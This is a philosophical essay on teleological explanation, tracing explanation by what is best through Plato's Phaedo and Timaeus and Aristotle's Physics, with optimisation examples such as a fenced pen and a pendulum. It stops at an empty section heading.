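# Explaining things by what is best: final causes from Plato to optimising systems

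## What it means to explain something by its good outcome

A teleological explanation accounts for a thing or an event by an outcome that it serves or tends to bring about. The name comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Suppose a kettle is boiling and a visitor asks why. One answer is that an electric element is heating the water. Another, the teleological one, is that Anna, who lives there, wants tea. Both answers are true, and the visitor could know either one without knowing the other.

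The tea is easy to explain because Anna wants it and presses the switch. Philosophers have argued since Plato about cases where there is no obvious person who wants the outcome and acts to bring it about. For example, an animal's front teeth are sharp and its back teeth are broad, which suits biting and chewing, but philosophers disagree about whether the teeth are like that because it is good for the animal. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates says he hoped for this kind of explanation for everything in nature, and complains that the older philosopher Anaxagoras offered only air, ether and water.

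### The basic terms

In this report, an explanation says why something happens or is so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, philosophers of science never meant their theories to cover other uses of the word, such as explaining how to bake a pie or what a word means. They also distinguish explaining from describing. A field guide can describe a bird's plumage accurately without explaining why the species has it.

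An efficient cause is whatever starts or produces a change, such as the hot element in the kitchen or Anna's finger on the switch. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps that produce a result. Here, current runs through the element, whose resistance turns electrical energy into heat. The heat passes into the water, and at about 100 °C bubbles of vapour form throughout the liquid. Some earlier definitions required a mechanism to perform a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the minimal definition now in wide use requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon, so it includes mechanisms that serve no purpose. The greenhouse effect, for example, has a mechanism in which sunlight comes in through the atmosphere and certain gases absorb the infrared radiation on its way out. Someone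 can know every step of it without having settled whether the warmth is *for* anything.

A final cause is that for the sake of which something is or happens. The final cause of the kettle's boiling is the tea, which is puzzling because the tea does not exist yet, and may never exist if the power fails or the telephone rings. Vlastos (1969), in *Reasons and Causes in the Phaedo*, discusses the same puzzle using a man who walks after dinner for the sake of his health. The health does not exist while he walks, and he might die of a heart attack on the way. Vlastos argues that to find a cause in the modern sense, we have to look to the man's mind. His *expectation* of health, together with a strong enough desire for it, could cause the walk, since both exist before he sets out. In the same way, Anna's wish for tea comes before the boiling, so the explanation does not require a cause that comes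 after its effect.

An expected outcome can explain something only where there is a mind to expect it. A knife has no expectations, yet people say that it is sharp because its function is to cut. Tugby, in *Teleology*, points out that a knife can have this function even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting that could have caused its sharpness. The old complaint that teleology needs backwards causation therefore looks mistaken. Tugby grants that a harder problem remains, which is to explain what it is about an unused thing now that directs it at an outcome that may never come.

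### "Cause" in Greek

The Greek word usually translated as "cause", *aitia*, has a broader meaning than the English word. In Homer, the related adjective *aitios* concerns guilt and never appears in the neuter, according to David Lévystone's study in *Cause and Explanation in Ancient Philosophy* (Ross and Vázquez, 2024). By the time of the philosophers, this family of words covered "cause", "reason" and "what is responsible", and modern translators hesitate between "cause" and "explanation".

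Vlastos shows how broad the Greek word *aitia* is with four answers to "why" questions, adapted from Aristotle. The Persians invaded Attica because the Athenians had raided Sardis. A statue is heavy because it is made of bronze. A man walks after dinner because of his health. The angle in a semicircle is a right angle because it is half of two right angles. A Greek speaker could call each of these an *aitia*, though only the raid on Sardis is a cause in the ordinary modern sense. So a Greek author who calls the good the *aitia* of something is claiming that the thing is so because of the good, but has not yet specified what "because" means or claimed that goodness makes the thing happen.

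Aristotle sorted the answers into four kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* pairs each with a question:

- the material cause: what is it made out of?
- the formal cause: what is it?
- the efficient cause: where does the change come from?
- the final cause: what is its good?

One thing can have several kinds of cause at once, and none rules out the others. In the *Physics*, Aristotle says that hard work causes fitness as the source of the change, while fitness causes hard work as its end. Similarly, the element is the source of the kettle's boiling, and the tea is its end.

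The last question on the list already involves goodness. Aristotle held that an end has to be what is best, not just what comes last. A life finishes in death, for example, but death is not what the life was for. He added that it makes no difference whether one speaks of the real good or the apparent good. That may be true for sorting causes into kinds, but the difference matters a great deal when deciding whether a particular explanation is true.

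### Three meanings of "the best"

"It happened because it was best" can mean at least three things. The outcome may be best for a particular thing. It may be best overall, counting everyone and everything it affects. Or some agent may judge it best, rightly or wrongly.

For the man on his evening walk, what he judges best, what is best for him and what is best overall can all differ. He judges a walk to be the best use of the hour and goes for one. But suppose his heart is weaker than he knows, so that resting in a chair would be best for him. Suppose also that a neighbour's child has just fallen dangerously ill, and that he owns the only car in the street but hasn't heard about the child. Driving the child to hospital would then be best overall, though he would lose some rest.

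Of the three, only his judgement explains what he did. The fact that a chair would have been better for him did not affect his action, and neither did the child's needs. If he had known about either, he might well have acted differently, but then the fact would have worked by changing his judgement. Human action is therefore a misleading model for the rest of nature. What is good influences people through their opinions about it, and those opinions have the same influence when they are false. Teeth have no opinions, so anyone who says that they are sharp because that is best must either hold that an outside agent judged it best and arranged it, or hold that what is best for the animal (or best overall) can make a difference without anybody judging it so.

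The two meanings of "best" that do not depend on opinion also have problems. Something can be "best for" a thing only if that thing has interests. An animal plainly has interests and a plant arguably does, but it is hard to say what would be best for a pebble. Judging what is "best overall" requires a way to weigh one party's gain against another's loss, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about the weights.

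### Optimisation

Mathematicians and engineers use "best" in a narrower sense. An optimisation problem has a set of options, constraints that rule some of them out, and an objective function, which gives each option a number. The optimum is the permitted option with the largest number, or the smallest if the goal is to minimise. In symbols, a permitted option *x\** maximises the function *f* if *f(x\*)* ≥ *f(x)* for every permitted option *x*.

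A farmer with 40 metres of fence wants to build a rectangular pen. The options are rectangles, the constraint is that the four sides add up to 40 metres, and the objective function is the area. If one side is *w* metres long, the side next to it must be 20 − *w*, so the area is *w*(20 − *w*). A pen of 5 by 15 metres encloses 75 square metres, one of 8 by 12 encloses 96, and a square of 10 by 10 encloses 100, which is the most the fence allows. If a ditch limits the pen to 8 metres in one direction, the optimum becomes 8 by 12, because the square is no longer available and "best" in this vocabulary always means best among the available options. With unlimited fence and land there would be no optimum, because the farmer could always build a bigger pen.

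The mathematics would be the same if the farmer did not want a large pen. The option that maximises *f* also minimises −*f*, so whether we call it the best or the worst depends on a choice of sign. And some optima are good for nobody. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives a pendulum returning to rest as a clear case of a system that is not goal-directed. Yet the pendulum settles at the lowest position that the length of its rod permits. That position is an optimum, with height as the objective function to be minimised, but neither the pendulum nor anyone else is better off for its resting there.

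### Four questions

These distinctions give four questions to put to anyone who explains a thing by its being best.

1. Best by what standard, and for whom?
2. What carries the good into effect?
3. What would have happened if something else had been best?
4. Does goodness do the explaining, or only the fact that some quantity is at an extreme?

Without a standard, the explanation is too easy to give, because nearly anything is best by some measure. Tugby reports that some philosophers in Aristotle's tradition define the good for a thing as whatever fulfils its natural end. They may be right, but on that definition we cannot explain why a thing has its end by saying that the end is good, because that would explain the end by itself. Tugby leaves open whether a claim about something's function involves a value judgement at all, so a teleological explanation need not be an explanation by the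 good. For example, we can explain a poisoner's preparations by their end without calling that end good.

When Anna makes tea because she thinks it would be nice, we know how the good outcome comes about. She gets up and presses the switch, and the electricity heats the water. In a thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and so switches the heating on or off. People become suspicious of explanations by good outcomes when nobody can name a mechanism like these. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996) includes the biologist Ernst Mayr's list of worries about teleology, among them that it posits a special life force and that it finds the work of a mind where there is none. Both complaints are about bad accounts of the mechanism, and they leave open the possibility of a good one.

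Philosophers of science test causal explanations in general by asking what would have happened otherwise. On James Woodward's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), a good explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. Claims about usefulness can fail in the same way. Noses hold up spectacles well, but they would have the same shape even if a different shape held spectacles up better, so this usefulness does not explain their shape. The explanation of the kettle passes the test, because the water would have stayed cold if Anna had preferred it cold. The test also confirms that what the man judged best, rather than what was best for him, explains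 his evening walk. He walked even though a chair really was better for him, but he would have stayed in it if he had judged it better.

Passing that test is not quite enough, as the pendulum shows. If the pivot is moved to the left, the lowest point moves with it, and the pendulum comes to rest in the new place. To find out whether goodness plays any part, one has to leave the heights as they are and change how good the lowest position is. Suppose a wire across the bottom of the arc sets off a bomb when the pendulum comes to rest there. The lowest position is now a disaster for everyone nearby, but the pendulum still settles into it. If Anna's tea is poisoned, she will leave the kettle off if she has found out, but she will still boil it if she hasn't.

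Bedau's example of a system that does have a goal, a woodpecker hunting for grubs, is harder to classify. The bird need not have any view about what is best. But the grubs feed it, and woodpeckers that hunted for something useless would have starved.

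## Socrates' demand that each thing be explained by what is best for it

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates spends the day of his execution in an Athenian prison, discussing with friends whether the soul survives death. One of them, Cebes, objects that a soul might wear out several bodies and still perish in the end. Socrates replies that a proper answer would have to deal with why anything comes into being or passes away, and he offers to tell them how he looked into that question when he was young. His demand for explanations by what is best comes in the middle of this story, which runs from 96a to 99d in the page numbering that modern editions share. Vlastos warns against identifying Plato's character wholly with the historical Socrates, though parts of the story may fit the real man's life.

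### Why one and one make two

The young Socrates was passionate about natural science. He asked whether we think with our blood, or with air or fire, or whether the brain gives us hearing, sight and smell, and memory and opinion come from these. He came away less sure than before, doubting even that people grow by eating and drinking, which he had once thought obvious.

Simple comparisons also began to trouble Socrates. People say that one man is taller than another by a head, but then the same head makes one man taller and the other shorter. A head is also small, which makes it an odd cause of anyone's being big. Addition puzzled him too. When one thing is put beside another, he could not tell whether the first thing or the added one had become two, or why moving them together should make them two when each was one while they were apart. Cutting one thing in half also makes two, even though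 cutting is the opposite of bringing together.

Socrates is puzzled that some pairs come from adding and others from dividing. Bailey (2014), in *Platonic Causes Revisited*, grants that it is reasonable to see no puzzle here, and traces the trouble to a very strict principle about causes. Under this principle, one thing is never the cause of a result if the result sometimes comes from something else, or if the same thing sometimes leads to a different result. By this standard a cricket ball does not cause a window to break, because a golf ball would have broken it too. Bailey suggests that the standard looks less strange if we describe the effect finely enough, since only a cricket ball breaks a window in exactly the way a cricket ball does.

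I. M. Crombie, writing in 1963, found "a nest of confusions" here. According to Vlastos, Crombie's charge was that Plato had mixed up mathematical questions with other kinds and had failed to separate the different senses of phrases like "in virtue of". Vlastos thinks the confusion belonged to the young Socrates, and that Plato is exposing it. The young Socrates had mistaken a truth of arithmetic for the result of a physical process. Two things are two however far apart they are, so their closeness cannot be the reason they are two.

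Vlastos identifies a slip in the complaint about cutting that he had never seen anyone else point out. Adding brings two units together, whereas cutting separates the parts of one unit, so the opposite processes do not act on the same items. He attributes such slips to Plato's lack of a logic of relations.

This diagnosis fits the arithmetic, but it helps less with the bones and sinews that Socrates goes on to discuss. Nobody in that example mistakes a sum for a physical event, yet Socrates objects to the bones on much the same grounds as he objected to the head. Bailey's strict principle more plausibly applies to the whole passage.

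### What Socrates hoped to read in Anaxagoras

Socrates once heard a man reading from a book in which Anaxagoras said that Mind (in Greek *nous*, which also means "intelligence") orders and causes all things. He was delighted, and inferred that if Mind arranges everything, it will arrange each thing in whatever way is best. He concluded that anyone who wants to know why a thing comes into being, perishes or exists need only find out what it is best for that thing to be, to do, or to have done to it.

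Socrates expected Anaxagoras to tell him whether the earth is flat or round, and then to explain why it had to be so by showing that it was better that way. If the earth lay in the centre, Anaxagoras would show that the centre was the better place for it, and Socrates would ask for no other kind of cause. He expected the same kind of explanation for the sun, the moon and the stars, with their different speeds and their turnings.

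Socrates never settles whether he means best for the earth or best overall. In Plato's *Phaedo*, he starts with what is best for the particular thing, but a few lines later he hopes to learn "what is best for each and what is good for all in common" (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). Vázquez (2020), in *Teleology, Causation and the Atlas Motif in Plato's Phaedo*, finds no indication in the text of whom the best is supposed to be best for. This is a problem because the earth has no obvious interests. A central position might suit the people who live on the earth, or make the universe more orderly, but neither would benefit the earth itself. Socrates also speaks as if the good of one thing could not conflict with the good of another, and he gives no rule for cases where it does.

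The order of Socrates' questions creates another danger. He wants to hear the earth's shape first and the reason for it second. Once we know the earth is round, we can easily find something to admire in roundness, and if it had turned out flat, someone could have praised flatness for giving us a surface to stand on. Socrates has at least part of an answer. He says that the same knowledge covers what is best and what is worse, and he reads to learn about both. So Anaxagoras would also have had to show what is wrong with a flat earth, using a standard he had not made up to fit the answer.

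Socrates got hold of Anaxagoras' books and read them as fast as he could. He found that Anaxagoras made no use of Mind to explain particular things, and instead gave air, ether, water and other strange things as their causes.

### The argument from the prison cell

Socrates compares Anaxagoras to someone who says that Socrates does everything by intelligence, but then explains why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews. The bones are hard and meet at joints, and the sinews tighten and slacken, which lets him bend his legs. This person would likewise explain the conversation by voice, air and hearing. He would leave out the true causes, which are that the Athenians thought it better to condemn Socrates, and that Socrates therefore thought it better, and more just, to stay and take the punishment. If Socrates had thought it best to run away, the same bones and sinews would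 have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago.

We can set out the argument in steps.

1. Socrates' bones and sinews would have served him just as well for going to Megara.
2. Something that goes equally well with a result and with its opposite is not the cause of either.
3. So his bones and sinews are not the cause of his sitting in prison.
4. He sits there because he thinks it better and more just to stay. If he had thought it better to leave, he would have left.
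5. Without bones and sinews he could not have acted on either opinion.
6. So his opinion is the cause, and the bones and sinews are that without which the cause could not be a cause.
7. Air, ether and water stand to the arrangement of the world as bones and sinews stand to his sitting.
8. So Anaxagoras has named necessary conditions and left out the cause.

Socrates does not state the second step. It comes from Ebrey's *Making Room for Matter* (2014), which credits the idea to David Sedley. Ebrey points out that Socrates complains that the same bones could have been in Boeotia, just as the same head makes one man taller and another shorter. Most commentators have thought instead that Socrates rejects the bones because they have no purpose and do no reasoning. Ebrey's version is also the fairer argument to attribute to Socrates, because if he had ruled out bones simply for lacking a purpose,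 Anaxagoras could have asked why a cause needs one.

The principle that a thing cannot cause opposites conflicts with how we normally talk about causes. Fire melts wax and hardens clay, and we would say that the fire is a cause in both cases and that the difference comes from the wax and the clay. Ebrey's explanation is that Socrates assumes each change has exactly one cause. He keeps asking for *the* cause, and if there is only one, it must explain the whole change, which bones cannot do. Socrates' sixth step therefore depends on an assumption that he never defends. Aristotle dropped this assumption and, with his four kinds of cause, could count the bones as one cause among several.

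The fourth step is stronger. Socrates does not need to claim that his opinion made his staying inevitable. Ebrey imagines Socrates' friends kidnapping him and taking him to Boeotia. He would be there despite his opinion, but it would make no sense to say that he was there despite his bones.

### Would a better account of his body do?

In *Platonic Causes*, Sedley (1998) holds that causes in the dialogue are things rather than events or states of affairs, and that how a thing produces its effect is secondary. This may be why Socrates treats the bones and sinews as his opponent's whole case, since they are things and remain the same things wherever he goes.

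Yet the account that Socrates mocks contains more than a list of parts. It also explains that his legs are bent now because of how his sinews tighten and slacken. He has the same parts whether he sits or walks, but their condition differs. Someone who knew the state of every muscle in his body, and of the nerves and brain that drive them, could tell from this alone whether he was sitting on a bench or walking to Megara. The first step of the argument is false of such a description, and the third no longer follows. Socrates had himself considered the brain as a possible source of perception, memory and opinion, so a follower of Anaxagoras could reply that having an opinion about what is best is one more thing that a brain does.

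Socrates would not have agreed. Shortly before he tells his story, he argues that the soul cannot depend on the body as a tuning depends on the strings of a lyre, because the soul often opposes the body, for example when a thirsty man keeps himself from drinking. Whether or not that argument is good, the prison example does not add to it.

The distinction between a cause and a necessary condition survives. A list of Socrates' body parts would have been the same whether he stayed or fled, so it cannot explain why he stayed. His opinion may also be worth mentioning even when the full physical description is available. If he had sat with the other leg in front, or had stood up to stretch, different muscles would have been at work, but he would still have been in prison for the same reason. If the jury had acquitted him, he would have gone home. We can work out what he would have done in all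 these cases from his views about justice and the city's orders, whereas a record of his nerve signals on one morning, taken by itself, covers only that morning. Anyone who wanted to get him out would have had to know what he thought, as his friend Crito found when he tried.

So the opinion belongs in the explanation. But Socrates has not shown his stronger claim, that the opinion is the cause and the body isn't.

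### What is best and what seems best

Every cause Socrates gives for sitting in prison is an opinion. Wiitala, in *Causes in Plato's Phaedo*, counts four. The Athenians thought it better to vote against Socrates, and he believes it just and noble to undergo whatever penalty the city orders. Because of these two opinions, he thinks it more just to accept this penalty and better to stay in prison. If he had escaped, an opinion about what is best would have caused that too.

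Like the opinion that sent the man out on his evening walk, these opinions did not have to be true to have their effect. Vázquez discusses the Athenians, who thought they were doing what was best but brought about an injustice. Their opinion still put Socrates in prison, although a correct one would have set him free. So in the only example Socrates works through in detail, one of the causes is a mistake about what is best.

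Socrates wanted to explain the earth and the stars differently, by finding out what really is best rather than what Mind thinks is best. But if Mind can be wrong, as the jury was, the earth might lie off to one side because Mind mistook that for the best place. An astronomer who correctly worked out the best position would then be wrong about where the earth is. Socrates can move from "Mind orders everything" to "everything is as it is best for it to be" only if Mind is always right about what is best and always able to carry it out, but he states neither condition.

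He probably thought that the word *nous* already covered the first. Wiitala gives an example from Sophocles' *Antigone*, where Ismene tells her sister that there is no *nous* in doing what is excessive, by which she means burying their brother against the king's orders. She is criticising the act, not Antigone's ability to think. If "by intelligence" means "in the way that is truly intelligent", then whatever happens by intelligence is for the best by definition. This makes the inference valid but the premise much harder to establish, because it now requires that the mind at work in the heavens never makes a mistake.

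If we grant Socrates a Mind that never errs and that nothing obstructs, then had it been better for the earth to lie somewhere else, Mind would have known this and put it there. The goodness of the central position would then make a difference to where the earth is, though only because Mind recognises it. Without such a Mind, I can find nothing in the passage that connects the goodness of the position to the earth's being there.

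Socrates says that he acts from a "choice of the best". On Wiitala's reading, such a choice must both seem best and be best, so Socrates is claiming that his opinion about staying was correct. But he stayed on the bench because he held that opinion, not because it was correct. He also says that the good binds things and holds them together, and scolds other thinkers for ignoring this. But he does not say how it does this, and almost at once he admits that he has been unable to find out.

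Vázquez is more generous about the prison example. He counts it as a successful explanation of the kind Socrates wanted, because an agent orders something in the way he thinks best. It succeeds if that was the demand, but Socrates asked why the earth's position *is* best, and the example doesn't help answer that.

### How an opinion could move a leg

Wiitala notices that commentators have generally not explained how something's seeming best to Socrates could set his limbs in motion. He proposes that the causes Socrates accepts are norms. A norm, in his sense, sets the conditions that a thing must meet to fall under it, as a dress code sets what counts as proper dress. On this view, the fact that sitting seems better to Socrates sets conditions for doing what seems better to him: he must be in the prison, and his legs must bend and stay bent. That fact causes his sitting by being the norm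 he conforms to.

One advantage of the proposal is that it gives a single account of all the causes Socrates accepts. It also explains why a cause cannot produce its opposite, since running away does not meet the conditions for sitting still. And it handles odd cases. If the jailer tied a struggling Socrates to the bench, Socrates would be in a sitting position, but he would not be conforming to the norm of sitting, because his sinews would be straining against the ropes.

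In another of Wiitala's cases, Socrates escapes to Megara and regrets it, so that sitting in prison now seems the better course. The norm exists, but he cannot conform to it because he is in the wrong city, and Wiitala agrees that it causes nothing. Since a norm can exist without having any effect, something else has to account for the cases where a person does conform. Wiitala has given a good account of what it would be for Socrates' action to fit his opinion, but how the opinion moved his legs is still an open question.

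### The second sailing

Socrates then turns to theories about what keeps the earth in place. One thinker surrounds it with a vortex, so that the heavens hold it there. Another rests it on air, as if it were a flat kneading trough. Socrates says that these thinkers hope to find a new Atlas, stronger than the Titan who holds up the sky in the myths, and never consider that things might be where they are because it is best. He would gladly become anyone's pupil to learn about a cause of this kind. But he has neither discovered it himself nor learned it from anyone else, so he offers to show Cebes his "second sailing" in search of the cause.

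"Second sailing" is a proverb that Ferber (2021), in *Second Sailing towards Immortality and God*, traces to sailors who take to the oars when the wind fails. He argues that it means a second-best method, slower but safer. Socrates' method is to explain things by forms, which are unchanging things such as beauty itself and largeness itself. A beautiful thing is beautiful because it shares in beauty, though he does not commit himself to an account of how the sharing works. He calls this answer safe and perhaps foolish. In *Plato's Phaedo*, Ebrey (2023) interprets the contrast with natural science as a radical one. In Ebrey's reading, the scientists had proposed entirely the wrong sorts of causes, and Socrates uses forms to specify the right ones.

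Scholars disagree about whether Socrates has now given up on explaining things by what is best. Vlastos holds that he is doing without such explanations for now. The second sailing is another way of looking for causes, and those causes need not be purposes. If Socrates had thought that the forms supplied what he had wanted from Anaxagoras, he would not have said that he was still deprived of it. But J. T. Bedu-Addo and David Wiggins point out that the Greek verb is in a simple past tense, "I was deprived", which allows that he found it later. Vázquez replies that Greek often uses this tense where English would say "I have been deprived", so the tense is weak evidence either way.

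Vázquez suggests, more boldly, that the cause Socrates could not find is the new Atlas, and that Socrates never gave up explanation by the best. He argues that it would be strange for Socrates to scold others for ignoring a kind of cause and then drop it in the next sentence. The Greek allows this reading, but Vázquez knows of nobody else who adopts it, and the good that binds things together is the nearer thing for Socrates to be referring to. The usual reading is also not so strange, since Socrates could be sure that he was asking the right question and still admit that he had no answer.

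"Postponed" is therefore a better word than "abandoned". Socrates gives no argument against explaining things by what is best, and he says he would still be glad to learn how. Ferber says that Socrates changes his method but not his goal, and notes that Plato returned to the project in the *Timaeus*. In the *Phaedo*, though, Socrates does not return to it even when he has the chance. Near the end he gives his own view that the earth is round and lies in the middle of the heavens, where there is no more reason for it to move in one direction than in another. This would explain how the earth can stay put without a vortex or a cushion of air, but he does not say why the middle is the best place for it.

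## A craftsman or a nature as the source of good order

Plato took up Socrates' demand again in a later dialogue, the *Timaeus* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1929), in which a speaker called Timaeus describes how a divine craftsman made the world. The craftsman is good and copies an unchanging model, so he does not go wrong about what is best. But unlike the Mind that Socrates needed, he can be obstructed, because he works with fire, water, earth and air, which behaved in their own ways before he began.

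Timaeus calls this side of the world Necessity, and says that Reason persuaded it to bring most of what comes into being to the best end. Fire has no mind, so the persuasion must be a figure of speech. A potter does something similar with clay, which shrinks in the kiln whatever he wants. He makes the pot slightly too big so that it shrinks to the right size.

### How the eye works and what it is for

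Timaeus gives two explanations of sight. In the first, a mild fire inside us, of the same kind as daylight, flows out through the eyes and by day merges with the light outside into a single stream. When the stream strikes an object, it passes the object's motions back through the body to the soul, and we see. At night the inner fire meets nothing of its own kind and is extinguished.

He classes processes like these, along with heating, cooling, solidifying and dissolving, as auxiliary causes, which the god uses as servants in making things as good as possible. He complains that most people take them for the real causes. Socrates made the same complaint about the bones and sinews, but Timaeus, unlike him, is willing to call such things causes. He thinks a full account must describe them, provided that the intelligent causes come first.

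He then says that the god gave us eyes so that we could study the regular circling of the heavens and steady our own thinking by it. Watching the cycle of days, months and years, he says, led people to number, the idea of time and eventually philosophy. His optics is wrong, since no fire leaves the eye, but a correct account of the lens and the retina would do little by itself to confirm or refute the claim that sight is for studying the heavens.

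### Why the head has so little flesh

The thighs have thick flesh and the skull has almost none, although the skull holds the brain and seems to need the padding more. Timaeus says this is because dense bone and plentiful flesh cannot coexist with quick perception. If they could, he says, the head would have had them before any other part, and people would live at least twice as long, in better health and with less pain. Since they could not, the makers of mankind had to choose between giving people a longer but worse life and a shorter but better one, and they agreed that everyone should prefer the shorter.

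Bare bone would not do either, because of the heat and cold of the seasons. So the makers added skin, and then hair as a light roof that gives shade in summer and shelter in winter without obstructing perception. Timaeus also describes the mechanism by which the hair grows. Fire pricks holes in the skin, moisture pushes threads of skin material out through them, and the outside air drives the threads back so that they take root.

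This answers more of the questions one can ask about such an explanation than anything in the *Phaedo*. Timaeus identifies two goods and a limit on having both, and he ranks one good above the other, much as the farmer with a ditch across his field gets the best pen that the ditch allows. He even says what would have happened without the limit. But the ranking is the makers' own, and he gives no argument that would persuade someone who preferred the extra years. The limit is also less firm than he needs. He admits that the tongue is both fleshy and sensitive, and explains that the god made its flesh able to convey sensations by itself. He doesn't explain why the god could not have done the same for the scalp. He could perhaps answer that a tongue only has to taste, whereas the head has to think.

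He also explains a body part by what is best for creatures other than its owner, even ones that do not yet exist. Human fingernails, he says, are there because the makers knew that other animals would one day descend from men and would need claws.

We still need to explain how a craftsman who knows what is best gets his materials to move, just as we needed to explain how Socrates' opinion could bend his leg. Campbell (2021), in *Self-Motion and Cognition*, finds Plato's answer in the *Laws*, where soul moves things by its own motions, such as wishing, deliberating and believing truly or falsely. These take over the motions of bodies, such as growth and separation, which in turn produce heat, cold and other qualities. Campbell offers this passage in reply to John Dillon, who had denied that Plato ever specifies how a soul moves a body. Plato does identify which activities of soul move bodies,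 and he says that good order results only when understanding accompanies them, but he doesn't explain how a wish can move a bone.

### A nature instead of a craftsman

Aristotle agreed that animals have their parts for the sake of something good, but he had no craftsman to put them there. He thought an animal grows as it does because of its own nature, a source of change and rest inside it. A bed has no such source in so far as it is a bed. The sophist Antiphon had argued that a thing's real nature is its material, because if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sprouted, you would get wood and not another bed. Aristotle used the same reasoning to argue that, since men do come from men, a man's nature is his form, the organisation that makes him a man. Growth is the movement towards that form.

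Johnson (2005), in *Aristotle on Teleology*, regards Aristotle's appeal to natures as a radical alternative to the views of earlier thinkers, who had made an outside mind or god the primary cause of natural things. Gelber, in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology*, rules out reading Aristotle's teleology as involving an intelligent designer, a force reaching back from the future, or natures that form intentions.

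Aristotle expected the objection that nothing can have a purpose unless somebody deliberates. He replies that it is absurd to deny a purpose because we see no one deliberating, since a craft does not deliberate either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the timber, he adds, ships would grow naturally. A practised shipwright doesn't think about every plank, but he learned his trade from people who had, at some point, thought about what keeps out water. The example therefore shows that there can be purpose without present deliberation, but it doesn't show that there can be purpose without any thought in its history.

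### Rain, teeth and Empedocles

In the second book of the *Physics*, chapter 8, Aristotle sets out the case against his own view. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and falls, and the corn grows as a result, but it does not rain *in order that* the corn may grow. If a man's crop rots on the threshing-floor, nobody thinks that it rained in order to rot it. In the same way, front teeth may come up sharp and back teeth broad because the materials make them do so, and their usefulness may be a coincidence. Aristotle links the idea to Empedocles, a poet and philosopher of the fifth century BC. On this account, animals survived where all their parts happened to come together as if for a purpose. The others, like Empedocles' oxen with human faces, perished and are still perishing.

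Aristotle's main reply runs as follows.

1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that comes about by coincidence does so always or for the most part.
3. Such things come about either by coincidence or for the sake of something.
4. So they come about for the sake of something.

For the second step, he points out that people call frequent rain a coincidence in the height of summer but not in winter.

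Aristotle's notion of coincidence is stricter than "unplanned". Meyer (1992), in *Aristotle, Teleology, and Reduction*, explains it with two men who meet in the market, one of whom owes the other money. Each had a reason for being there, but if either had set out a few minutes earlier or later, they would have missed each other, and nothing would have brought them together anyway. A skilled cook, by contrast, can make a good dinner from whatever is in the larder, using aubergines if there is no beef. On Meyer's reading, Aristotle's opponents hold that useful teeth are like the meeting, in that everything had to go just right. Aristotle's evidence that such teeth come up reliably counts against this view.

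Meyer also concludes that Aristotle need not deny another of his opponents' beliefs, that the material elements make everything happen of necessity. A result can follow inevitably from its actual causes even if it would also have come about under many other conditions.

In *Physics* II.8, Aristotle gives several arguments that nature acts for ends. Spiders and swallows build without craft or inquiry, and plants grow leaves to shade their fruit and send roots down for food, so acting for an end does not require thought. If houses grew naturally, they would form in the same order in which builders construct them. Aristotle also compares monstrous births, which can result from defective seed, to a doctor's pouring out the wrong dose, since both are failures to reach an end. This last argument helps only someone who already accepts that nature has ends. A two-headed calf is rare and soon dies,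 but calling it a *failure* presupposes that something was aiming at one head.

### Where the reply from regularity fails

The third step is a problem for Aristotle even without Empedocles. Winter rain is regular, so by this argument it must fall for the sake of something. Some interpreters accept this, and Sedley, in *Creationism and Its Critics in Antiquity*, finds virtually no exceptions to Aristotle's rule that whatever happens regularly has a purpose. But in his zoology Aristotle calls bile a useless residue that arises from necessity, as Gelber points out, and animals that have bile have it regularly. Limiting the argument to regular results that do some good would exclude bile, but it would still imply that rain falls for the sake of the corn.

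The reply fails at the second step as an argument against survival of the fit. Suppose that out of a thousand animals thrown together at random, ten have sharp teeth in front and broad ones behind, and the rest starve. If the ten breed true, all their descendants will have well-arranged teeth. A later naturalist would find the regularity that Aristotle describes. It would be no coincidence that the animals around him could chew, but the arrangement would first have arisen by coincidence.

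So regularity now is no evidence about the origin. It does count against the view that each new animal's teeth are well arranged by chance, and Meyer shows that Aristotle attributed something close to this view to Empedocles. Aristotle says that if anything can come from any seed, there should have been olive-headed vines as well as man-headed oxen. But he is relying here on the fact that olives come from olive seed and men from men. A theory of survival needs this kind of inheritance, and Empedocles' proposal, as Aristotle reports it, lacks it. Darwin's theory of natural selection later combined inheritance with survival. Aristotle had no reason to ask about a first generation, because he believed that the world and its kinds of animals had always existed.

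### The saw that must be iron

The opponents said that things happen "of necessity". Aristotle answers in the next chapter that things can be necessary in two ways. His example is a wall, which is there to shelter and protect things. Someone might explain it by saying that heavy things naturally sink and light ones rise, so the stones went to the bottom, the earth settled above them and the timber ended up on top. Aristotle agrees that there would be no wall without heavy stones, but he says they account for it only as its material.

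A saw illustrates the other kind of necessity, which scholars call hypothetical. A saw is for cutting in a certain way, which requires teeth of a certain kind, and such teeth must be made of iron. So if there is to be a saw, there must be iron. Cooper (1987), in *Hypothetical Necessity and Natural Teleology*, stresses that the "if" clause always names a goal, and that Aristotle regularly puts it in the future ("if this *is to be*"). Iron is necessary for the saw, but the presence of iron does not make it necessary that there will be a saw.

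Strictly, the purpose requires only that the material be hard. When Aristotle makes the same point with an axe, he allows it to be bronze or iron. A purpose therefore narrows the choice of material without always settling it, and explaining why a particular axe is bronze may depend on which metals the smith had available.

Hypothetical necessity can work alongside the ordinary kind. Aristotle, like Plato, explains the hair on our heads as protection against heat and cold. He adds that it also grows there of necessity, because the brain is moist, the skull has seams, and much moisture and heat must produce much growth. He also recognises parts that an animal could do without, and Gelber gives the example of testicles. Aristotle thought that fish and snakes reproduce without them, so he concluded that they are not necessary and that other animals have them because it is better, since they steady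 the movement of the seed.

### Better for the thing itself

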